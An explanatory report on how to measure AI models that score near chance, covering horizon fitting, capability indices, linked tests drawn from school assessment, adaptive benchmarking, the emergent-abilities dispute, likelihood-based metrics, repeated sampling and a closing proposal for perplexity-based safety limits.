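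The curve for METR's own set of about 230 tasks has no chance term. In a March 2026 note, METR explains how sensitive the results have become as fewer tasks remain hard for the strongest models. METR also reports that, until that month, the fitting program mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

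Most of the tasks are too long for a weak model, so a curve that is too shallow predicts more successes on them than the model achieves. The program compensates by shifting the whole curve towards shorter tasks. For a strong model, the shallow curve predicts too many failures on short tasks, so the program shifts it towards longer ones. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

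Estimates at the top also depend on assumptions, as the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered the estimate because the fitted curve could be steeper once it no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, but the new estimates usually stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

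Using one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than estimating a separate slope for each. This should especially help with models near either end of the scale, whose own results provide little information about their slope. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the data with a Bayesian item response model and found that several growth curves described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

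### An index with four abilities and human test-takers

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a fixed guessing floor, so on a four-option test the expected score starts at 25%.

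Putting the floor in the curve handles lucky guesses better than subtracting it from the score, because the noise remains substantial around an expected score of 25% but almost vanishes around a corrected score of 0%. Suppose both methods use a benchmark noise of 0.1. With subtraction, 61 right answers on GPQA Diamond would be about 150 times as likely at the best-fitting ability as from near-guessing. With the floor in the curve, they would be only about 1.3 times as likely. Counting the answers directly gives a factor of 5, so putting the floor in the curve is cautious here. It can also treat the 22% that one group of people, "Skilled Generalists", scored on GPQA Diamond as ordinary bad luck.

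Even with a correct floor, most of the data is missing. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and added a mild preference for estimates that place newer models in a family above older ones.

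Even then, four of the ten runs rated 18 models differently from the other six on the ability for long practical tasks. They placed nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower and nine older models from 2022 and 2023 higher. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well, so someone using this index to compare early models with later, smaller ones could reach different conclusions from the same data. The index has no ceiling yet, and the researchers suggest adding one so that the fit doesn't treat a saturated benchmark as an extremely difficult one.

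### Adding a model's size

Kearns also fixes the floor at 1/k, but uses the number of parameters to help estimate capabilities. His *structured capabilities model* covers 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Before fitting it, he converts each score to the logit of its corrected score. This logit is undefined for scores at or below chance, so they need a separate rule before they can enter the analysis. On a two-option task with 250 questions, just over half of pure guessers would score at or below chance.

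Scores slightly above chance are also unstable. On such a task, going from 126 to 127 right answers changes the transformed score by 0.70, while going from 175 to 176 changes it by only 0.03. The later steps use a single error variance for each task, so they don't account for the first change being much more likely to be luck.

The transformation can affect how many abilities the data seem to contain. In an ordinary analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. With the scores transformed and model size included in the analysis, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for size. But the shares were almost the same with the transformation alone (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation probably caused most of the change from the raw-score result.

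Kearns tested predictions by fitting each held-out task to the lowest 80% of scores and predicting the highest 20%. The structured model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This tests how well weaker results predict stronger ones, not whether the weakest models are in the right place.

### The methods compared

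| Method | Chance level | Zeros and scores below chance | Very weak models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | No floor in the curve | Fitted on the flat end of the curve | Included with at least four scores of any size; main analysis starts in 2023 |
| Epoch AI, current index | Rescaled to 0 | Clipped to 0.001 | Left out without four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, or if released before 2023 |
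| METR, July 2025 | Fixed at 1/n, 1/1000 or 0 | No finite horizon from an overall score at or below chance | Very sensitive to the chance term |
| METR, March 2026 | No chance term | No finite horizon if every task is a failure | Sensitive to the slope; an earlier penalty made horizons too short |
| *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* | Fixed floor in the curve | Scores below the floor count as noise | Included, but 18 older or small models move between runs |
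| Kearns | Fixed at 1/k | No transformed value at or below chance | Number of parameters helps to place them |

For weak models, it would probably be best to combine a fixed floor in the curve, as in the four-axis index, with Epoch AI's requirement of several informative scores. The floor would keep lucky guesses from looking like strong evidence of ability, and the requirement would keep models with only chance-level scores from getting a precise place in the index.

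## Can easier tests place weak models on the same scale?

A model that scores at chance on a hard test may score well above chance on an easier one. Schools have long given weak pupils an easier test and linked it to the harder one, so that scores on both fit on one scale. This can also work for AI models, as long as the scores used to link the tests are well away from the floor and the ceiling.

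### A chain of three tests

Evaluators can link two tests by giving both to some of the same test-takers, or by including some of the same questions in both. The table shows a chain of three tests linked in the first way, using invented data for four models. Every question has four options. Within each test, all questions are equally hard and have a discrimination of 1. The last column is in logits, where 0 is the difficulty of the easy test.

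| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 40% | | | −1.39 |
| J | 85% | 40% | | 1.39 |
| K | | 85% | 40% | 4.16 |
| L | | | 85% | 6.93 |

Chance correction turns 85% into 80% and 40% into 20%, which are logits of 1.39 and −1.39. Model J is therefore 1.39 logits above the easy test and 1.39 below the middle one, so the middle test has a difficulty of 2.77. By the same reasoning, K's scores give the hard test a difficulty of 5.55. L is 8.3 logits above H, although they have no test in common.

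Each link adds some error. With 200 questions per test, the standard error of the distance from H to L is about 0.6 logits. Using ten linking models at each step instead of one would lower it to about 0.4 and reduce the effect of any one model being unusually good at one test.

Now suppose that J and K don't exist, and someone tries to link the easy and hard tests by giving both to H. The chain predicts that H would score 25.07% on the hard test, which is effectively chance. That score shows that the hard test is far above H, but not how far. Even on a test as long as MMLU, a score of 25% is compatible with knowing up to about 1% of the answers, so the hard test could be 4.6 logits above H, or 7, or 50. L's distance from H would be equally uncertain. Adding more models at chance would hardly help, because each would give only another lower limit on how far the hard test is above that model.

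A program that ignores guessing would treat the same 25% score as a logit of −1.10 and place the hard test 1.1 logits above H, when the true distance is 6.9.

### Testing pupils below their grade

*Out-of-level testing* means giving a pupil a test written for another grade, usually a lower one. *States' Procedures for Ensuring Out-of-Level Test Instrument Quality* (Minnema, Thurlow and colleagues, 2004) reports that American schools began using it in the 1960s to evaluate Title I, the federal programme for disadvantaged pupils. The paper traces the case for it to a 1973 study by Ayrer and McNamara, who expected it to give more reliable and more valid scores for pupils working below their grade. Theory and later research support the claim about reliability, since pupils' scores contain more random error when a test is much too hard for them, but the claim about validity is more disputed.

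Raffeld (1980), in *Toward Functional Criteria for Functional-Level Testing in Title I Evaluation*, recommended an easier test for pupils who score at or below the chance level, because pupils who fail repeatedly at the start of a test are likely to stop trying. On a test of 40 four-option questions, this rule would not retest about 42% of pure guessers, because they would score above chance by luck. Retesting everyone with 15 or fewer right answers, a score not significantly above chance, would catch about 97% of pure guessers.

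Echternacht (1989), in *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students*, advised schools not to give pupils easier tests at all, because these tests don't cover what the pupil's class is learning and have no norms for comparing the pupil with others in the same grade. Echternacht also objected that scores on tests of different difficulty aren't comparable, that the publishers' linking scales are "loaded with error", and that out-of-level scores seem too low. The last objection may support using easier tests. If lucky guesses inflated pupils' scores on the harder test, their scores on an easier one should be lower.

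The objections about content and linking are harder to answer. Minnema and colleagues point out that a school gains precision by using an easier test but loses some of it when estimating how the pupil would have done on the harder one, because both tests contribute error. A reading test can also be linked to a mathematics test arithmetically, but the result would be misleading. In 1999 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that putting all the commercial and state achievement tests then in use on a single scale was "not feasible".

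AI evaluators have one advantage over that committee, because they can give the same language model dozens of benchmarks. But they still face the problem that tests differ in content. If an easy test measures commonsense and a hard one measures research mathematics, a model's position on the first may be a poor guide to how far it is from solving problems on the second.

### When achievement is too low to estimate

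TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools, classes pupils' achievement as "too low for estimation" if it is no better than they could get by guessing on the multiple-choice questions (*Percentages of Students with Achievement Too Low for Estimation*). These pupils still receive scale scores, but TIMSS publishes a country's average with a warning if they make up more than 15% of its pupils, and with a stronger warning if they make up more than 25%.

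Most of these pupils get some answers right, so counting only zero scores would miss them. In Iran in 2023, 21% of fourth graders scored too low in mathematics for their achievement to be estimated, but only 4% earned no points, according to TIMSS's *Percentages of Students with Mathematics Achievement Too Low for Estimation* (2024). In Brazil the figures were 16% and 5%.

An easier test seems to reduce the number of pupils who score too low for estimation. In 2019, countries could choose a less difficult version of the fourth-grade mathematics test, but not of the science test. The table gives the share of such pupils in six countries.

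| Country | Mathematics version | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Less difficult | 6% | 28% |
| Morocco | Less difficult | 6% | 17% |
| Philippines | Less difficult | 20% | 34% |
| Iran | Regular | 14% | 9% |
| Oman | Regular | 14% | 10% |
| Chile | Regular | 12% | 5% |

The share was lower in mathematics than in science in all eleven countries that chose the less difficult version, and higher in mathematics in Iran, Oman and Chile, which used the regular version. The countries weren't assigned to a version at random, so other differences between them could contribute, but the contrast is large and consistent.

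### Equal averages, unmeasured pupils

A stronger comparison comes from 2015, when TIMSS introduced TIMSS Numeracy, a fourth-grade test with questions similar to the regular test's but with easier numbers and simpler procedures. In *Scaling the TIMSS 2015 Achievement Data*, Foy and Yin describe how they linked the two tests through shared questions. Numeracy had 124 questions, 22 of which also appeared in the regular test. Foy and Yin fixed the parameters of 21 shared questions at their values from the regular test, then estimated the parameters of all the other questions. The remaining shared question behaved differently in the two tests, so they excluded it from the link.

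Seven countries used Numeracy. *TIMSS 2015 International Results in Mathematics*, by Mullis, Martin and colleagues, reports that five of them (Bahrain, Indonesia, Iran, Kuwait and Morocco) also gave the regular test. *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments*, on UNESCO's education progress website SCOPE, reports that these five countries randomly assigned pupils to one of the two tests. The average scale scores from the two tests were almost the same.

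This is good evidence that the link worked for averages, but it doesn't show that either test measured the weakest pupils. SCOPE reports that 34% of pupils in Kuwait got none of 12 written-answer questions right, while only 3% got none of 15 multiple-choice questions right. We can learn very little from the second figure, because even if every pupil had guessed on 15 four-option questions, only about 1.3% would have got them all wrong. After adjustment for guessing, about a quarter of the pupils were probably too weak for the multiple-choice part to measure.

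That estimate comes from Gustafsson (2020), in *Floor effects and the comparability of developing country student test scores*. It appears in SCOPE's discussion of Kuwait, so it covers only Kuwaiti pupils, not those of all five countries, and SCOPE doesn't specify which version of the test they took. It roughly agrees with the official results in TIMSS's *Distribution of Mathematics Achievement* (2016), which reports that between 15% and 25% of Kuwait's pupils had achievement too low to estimate.

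The averages can agree even though many pupils are unmeasured, because TIMSS doesn't rely only on pupils' answers. Bezirhan and von Davier explain in *TIMSS Achievement Scaling Methodology* that it also uses questionnaires about pupils' backgrounds to predict their achievement, and draws each pupil's score at random from a range of plausible values. Two pupils with identical answers can therefore get different scores. This is reasonable for estimating a country's average, but they warn against treating the results as scores for individual pupils. Similarly, estimating a weak AI model's ability from its size or training computation may be about right on average for similar models, but it can't show whether a particular model is unusually good or bad.

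Treating such scores as individual results can lead to strange conclusions. In a Latin American study that SCOPE describes, three quarters of the pupils who did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions were still classed as proficient in reading. Gustafsson found that Numeracy had greatly reduced floor effects in TIMSS, and recommended that other studies add easy multiple-choice questions or more written-answer ones. SCOPE suggests, as a rough target, that tests be easy enough for average pupils to answer at least half the questions. The share of pupils at the floor is then usually 10% or less.

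### Which questions form the link

Shared questions can distort the link between tests even when they are informative. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, used data for grades 3 to 7 from i-Ready, an American mathematics test. They linked neighbouring grades with the Rasch model in three ways, using shared questions from the upper grade, the lower grade or both. Estimated growth from grade to grade was much larger with the upper-grade questions than with the lower-grade ones, and using both gave results in between.

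The cause is probably teaching. If the older pupils have just studied a topic that the younger ones have never met, the difference in their success on its questions will overstate the growth in general mathematical ability. Guessing is an unlikely cause, because it makes growth look smaller on a Rasch scale, especially with hard questions. Student and colleagues conclude that upper-grade questions pose the greater threat to comparability, even though they tend to show the most growth.

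Links between AI benchmarks can have the same bias if newer models were trained for the shared questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the letter format, so a scale linked through questions answered by letter would place older and newer models further apart than one linked through scoring the answer text. Comparing the distances given by several kinds of questions would reveal such a problem, though it wouldn't show which distance is right.

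### Old models on new tests, or new models on old ones

To place two generations of AI models on the same scale, evaluators can run old models on new tests or new models on old tests. If the generations are far apart, neither option is informative, because the old models score at the floor and the new ones at the ceiling. If the gap is moderate, running new models on old tests works better for multiple-choice tests, because guessing adds noise only when a model doesn't know the answer. For example, a four-option question with a discrimination of 1 gives about six times as much information about the ability of a model three logits above the question's difficulty as it does for a model three logits below.

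Errors in the answer key reduce this advantage. If 3% of the key is wrong, the stronger model's score provides about half as much information, and if the error rate is unknown, the model's distance from the test is uncertain. New models may also have memorised old questions. On free-response tests without errors, the two options are about equally informative, since an old model can't gain points by guessing. New models have the practical advantage of being available, whereas outsiders can no longer run an old model once its company has withdrawn it.

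The best links come from models between the two generations, like J and K in the chain. Llama-3-70B is a real example, scoring 79.8% on MMLU in tests by Gu and colleagues and about 39.8% on GPQA on Hugging Face's leaderboard. After chance correction, these scores differ by 2.4 logits, and both are well away from the ends of the scale. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 2.1 logits below Llama-3-70B. If the two tests separate models equally steeply, GPT-3 would score about 27% on GPQA. That score would be indistinguishable from guessing on a 198-question test, so running GPT-3 on GPQA would add almost nothing to the prediction from the link.

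One model is too few to link the two tests reliably, and these scores come from different testing set-ups. Evaluators who want to place early models more precisely would do better to run a dozen intermediate models on both tests than to run the early models on the new test.

### Choosing questions near a model's level

An evaluator can also adjust the difficulty within a single test. *Adaptive testing* chooses each question based on the answers so far, so a weak test-taker soon gets easier questions and a strong one gets harder ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models with a method called Fluid Benchmarking.

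They first fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. This gave every question a difficulty and a discrimination. The test of a new model then follows a loop:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unused question with the most information at that ability, generally one with a high discrimination and a difficulty close to the ability.
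3. Ask that question, update the estimate and repeat until the planned number of questions is reached.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each. The earliest checkpoints are close to random text generators, so they resemble the weak models that hard tests fail to measure. On HellaSwag, the method used very easy questions for early checkpoints and harder ones for later checkpoints.

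The next table compares it with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen questions, using 100 questions per benchmark. Fluctuation is the total of the ups and downs between checkpoints, divided by the net change over the training run, so a steadily rising curve would score about 1. Order is the rank correlation between a checkpoint's position in training and its result, so it would be 1 if every checkpoint did better than the one before.

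| Benchmark | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive | Order, random | Order, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.7 | 6.3 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 22.2 | 9.1 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| WinoGrande | 14.6 | 5.8 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.2 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The improvement in fluctuation comes mainly from choosing suitable questions. When Hofmann and colleagues estimated ability from randomly chosen questions, fluctuation fell only to 20.8 on MMLU and rose to 12.0 on HellaSwag. Averaged over the six benchmarks, just 50 adaptive questions gave smoother curves than accuracy on the complete benchmarks, with a fluctuation of 6.5 compared with 23.8.

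The large gain on MMLU needs some caution because the fluctuation measure divides by a run's net change. A run that stays near the floor has almost no net change, so its fluctuation comes out huge. Two of the six models were from the Pythia family, which scored at chance on MMLU in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Adaptive testing also had its lowest result for order on MMLU, at 0.67. One likely reason is that MMLU has few questions easy enough for early checkpoints, and adaptive testing can only choose from the questions in the benchmark.

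The method also does not account for guessing, so its estimates on multiple-choice tests look more precise than they are. It would give a pure guesser easier and easier questions, and the guesser would still get only a quarter of them right. With a discrimination of 1, the method would place the guesser about 1.1 logits below the easiest questions, a definite position that depends entirely on which questions the benchmark includes. Adding a guessing floor to the curve, and reporting "below the range of this test" for models that stay at chance on the easiest questions, would avoid this problem.

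Hofmann and colleagues note a similar limit at the top of the scale. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't separate new models that are strong enough to answer them. Refitting the difficulties with newer models' answers solves this. By the same logic, placing very weak models requires other weak models' answers to easy questions, which evaluators have little reason to collect once those questions are too easy for the best models.

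Fluid Benchmarking keeps a separate scale for each benchmark, so it doesn't link an easy benchmark to a hard one. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, and the results were worse. For example, the model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training according to TruthfulQA, but its estimated ability on the combined scale rose. The combined scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend, which hid the decline.

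## What can be measured when right-or-wrong scores sit at the floor?

Accuracy ignores how close a model came to the right answer. If one model gives the right option a probability of 5% and another gives it 30%, both score zero when each gives some other option a higher probability. Measures based on these probabilities, or on many attempts at the same question, can often distinguish between weak models when accuracy can't. But some have their own chance level, and most need more access to a model than its developer offers.

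### Two wrong answers to one question

Suppose models M and N answer the same four-option question, with these probabilities:

| Model | Right option | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Third wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| N | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Both choose the first wrong option. The simplest finer measure is the probability of the right option, and another is its natural logarithm. A third, the *Brier score*, adds up the squared errors over all the options:

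Brier score = Σ(y − p)²,

where p is an option's probability and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2.

| Measure | M | N | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 25% on average |
| Probability of the right option | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Its logarithm | −3.00 | −1.20 | −1.39 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

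N does better than M on all three finer measures, and M does worse than a model that gives every option equal probability. A single question is weak evidence, but a consistent difference over several hundred would show that N has partial knowledge that M lacks.

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If M lowered its probability on the right option from 5% to 0.5% and moved the difference to the first wrong option, the logarithm would fall by 2.3 but the Brier score would rise by less than 0.2. A few such answers can therefore dominate an average of logarithms.

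When a program scores options by their text, it starts with the likelihood that the model would write the correct text, out of everything it could write. Dividing this by the total for all the options gives percentages like those in the first table. Suppose a model gives each of the four texts a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 early in training and 1 in 1,000 later. The correct option's share stays at 25%, while the natural logarithm of its likelihood rises by 4.6. The model may have learned only that a scientific term usually follows a science question, and not which term is right. The likelihood of the correct text is often the first measure to change in training, but it is the least specific evidence of knowledge.

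How an evaluator extracts an answer can matter as much as the formula. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five methods on seven kinds of question about irony, humour and other indirect language. No method was best for all four language models. The choice seemed to matter more for the weaker models, so anyone measuring models near the floor should choose a method before seeing the results.

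### The dispute over emergent abilities

Finer measures became central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability to do tasks given in a prompt is emergent if performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random. GPT-3's MMLU scores fit this description, since the three smaller sizes scored near 25% and the largest scored 43.9%. If abilities do appear this way, researchers cannot use tests of small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do.

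Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the metric. For example, if answers must match exactly and a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Each token right | Whole answer right | Logarithm of the probability of the whole answer |
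|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | −1.1 |
| 99% | 90% | −0.1 |

The model improves in every row, but its exact-match score stays near zero for the first two and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 such questions, a model in the first row would score exactly zero about 82% of the time. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became much smoother. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his colleagues still allowed for some genuine jumps.

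*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose a hidden score z grows with a model's scale s as z = a·ln s + b, and the benchmark records a success only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 at s = e^((τ − b)/a), even though z grows smoothly.

Critics replied that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where jumps remain. It also criticises the statistic that the 2023 paper used to search for jumps, which in effect divides the total improvement by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5.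 That is below the 2023 paper's threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

Models can also be compared by their *pretraining loss*, the average error in predicting the next token during the first stage of training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. They concluded that continuous measures can't remove this tipping point.

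This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't cause every jump, but it doesn't show that models gain knowledge suddenly. A model that can't yet connect letters to options may give each of four letters a probability of about 25%, which keeps its Brier score near 0.75, so probability and Brier score then have a floor too. OLMo-7B-0424 had usable text scores on MMLU while its letter scores were still at chance, so part of a jump on letter-format tests may come from learning the format.

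Luck in training can also look like emergence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, using different random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. It measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, to avoid the threshold of exact matching. The results still fell into clusters, so models that differed only in their seed could end up good or bad at the task. If researchers train only one model of each size, and a large model happens to get a better seed than the smaller one before it, the difference will look like a sudden gain from size.

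*Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and at the same time during the training of small models. These changes suggest that the models really did reorganise internally, but not necessarily that they suddenly got better at answering benchmark questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another objection, from Lu and others, that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt.

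The dispute continues, but both sides can be right. Right-or-wrong scoring can produce a jump in scores when ability grew smoothly, and some models do learn abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric, prompt or subset of questions. A rise in accuracy from chance is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a sudden gain in ability, and accuracy that stays at chance is weak evidence that nothing improved.

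### Why the wrong options matter

Smooth measures would be more useful if they predicted when accuracy will leave the floor. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why such predictions are hard for multiple-choice tests. They scored five families of open models, with many sizes and training checkpoints, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute.

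They repeated this at each step from likelihood to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the log likelihood of the correct text correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they divided that likelihood by the total for the available options, only about 40% of the questions had correlations that high. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic they checked.

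The largest loss on ARC-Challenge therefore comes before anyone marks the answer right or wrong. It comes from comparing the right option with a few particular wrong ones, whose probabilities also change as models improve. Here is an invented example:

| Stage of training | Right option | Tempting wrong option | Other two options together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Later | 40% | 45% | 15% |

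If neither of the other two options exceeds 25%, the earlier model answers correctly and the later one doesn't, even though the later one gives the right option a higher probability. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the tempting option's probability as well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be possible with scaling laws for wrong options, which are formulas for how their probabilities change with computation.

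These correlations concern single questions, on which accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes much of the noise this causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others that found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks. Likelihood can also track computation closely without being the best measure of knowledge, because better language models tend to give sensible text a higher likelihood whether or not they can tell the right option from a plausible wrong one.

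### Which measures predict larger models?

Developers choosing training data can try many data sets on small models, but these models often score at chance on the benchmarks that matter. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 data sets. The ranking of the data sets at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two data sets would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better predictions for the same amount of computation.

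The choice of measure mattered most for very small models. Using continuous likelihood measures instead of accuracy, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the comparisons on several benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This took only 0.01% of the larger models' computation.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), also from the Allen Institute, explains why some measures work better. *Signal* is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and *noise* is how much its score fluctuates from one training step to the next. Using 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models, the researchers found that a higher ratio of signal to noise made small experiments more reliable guides to larger ones. Replacing accuracy with a measure based on the likelihood of the correct text often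 improved the ratio. Averaging results from several checkpoints also helped by reducing noise.

Both studies support using likelihoods to decide which of two similar small models is better. They give weaker support for using likelihoods to compare an old model with a much newer one, because the models in *DataDecide* differed mainly in data and size. Models from different generations also differ in tokenisers, formats and later training, which can all change a likelihood without a matching change in ability.

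### Zero on free-response tests

Free-response tests have no wrong options to compare, so an evaluator can instead ask the same question many times. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

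Seeing one success takes fewer attempts than measuring the success rate. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes, so reducing it to 20% takes about 25 successes, or about 25,000 attempts if the true rate is 0.1%. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.1%, but it could be anywhere between that and zero.

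Strong models can also score at this floor. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in each of five obscure languages. One of these, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the obscure languages ranged from 0% to 11%. No model solved any of the 60 harder problems in these languages, with or without solved examples in the prompt.

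A model that fails one attempt at each of 60 problems could still have an average success rate of up to about 5%. Sharma and Chopra also ran a check with eight attempts per problem and took the result as a sign of a real limit on capability. If a model made eight attempts at each of the 60 harder problems and all 480 failed, that would rule out an average success rate above about 0.6%. But if the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 62% chance that all 480 attempts failed.

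Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring low success rates by mass sampling, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. PassUntil samples answers until the model has succeeded r times, rather than for a fixed number of attempts. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Measured this way, small models that scored almost the same on ordinary tests improved steadily with size. Hu and colleagues used these results to predict the code-writing performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a deviation of only 0.05%. They also found tasks on which performance improved continuously but didn't follow the usual scaling formula, so better resolution didn't account for every case of apparent emergence.

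Comparisons between models have to use the same number of attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that the share of mathematics and programming problems that Pythia, Gemma and Llama models solve at least once follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A weak model with thousands of attempts can therefore match a much stronger one with a single attempt. The success rate per attempt avoids this problem.

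Mass sampling also picks up lucky guesses. A 0.1% success rate on the AIME is no evidence of mathematical ability, because pure guessing achieves the same rate, but it would be evidence of ability on a problem that requires a working program of some length. The method needs an automatic check that is reliable and takes little compute. If a grading program accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, every model will appear to succeed at least about 0.1% of the time.

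Partial credit is another way to get scores above zero. In *EsoLang-Bench*, a program scores only if it passes all six test cases. Giving a sixth of a point for each case passed would separate a nearly correct program from one that doesn't run. But partial credit can create a chance level where there was none. If a problem asks whether brackets balance, and the answer is "yes" in half of the test cases, a program that always prints "yes" earns half a point.

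Credit for intermediate steps is safer when the steps are hard to pass by luck. Sharma and Chopra found that models mostly failed to write valid code in the rarest programming languages, while in the more common ones they failed to translate the solution correctly. The share of programs that run would show part of this difference even if every final score were zero. That share would measure a different skill from solving the problem, so evaluators should report it separately.

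### Perplexity as a yardstick

The most general finer measure doesn't need a benchmark with questions. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts existing text. If a text has T tokens and the model gives each actual token the probability p, then

log-perplexity = −(1/T) Σ ln p,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. The log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss on that text. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4.

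Perplexity can still distinguish weak language models because even poorly trained ones do far better than chance on it. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* used perplexity to compare models that were indistinguishable on MMLU, and found that the perplexity of its generated models differed from that of trained ones by an average of 4.1% to 5.1%.

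On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers across the industry use perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text is central to understanding progress in AI, and that perplexity could help developers compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

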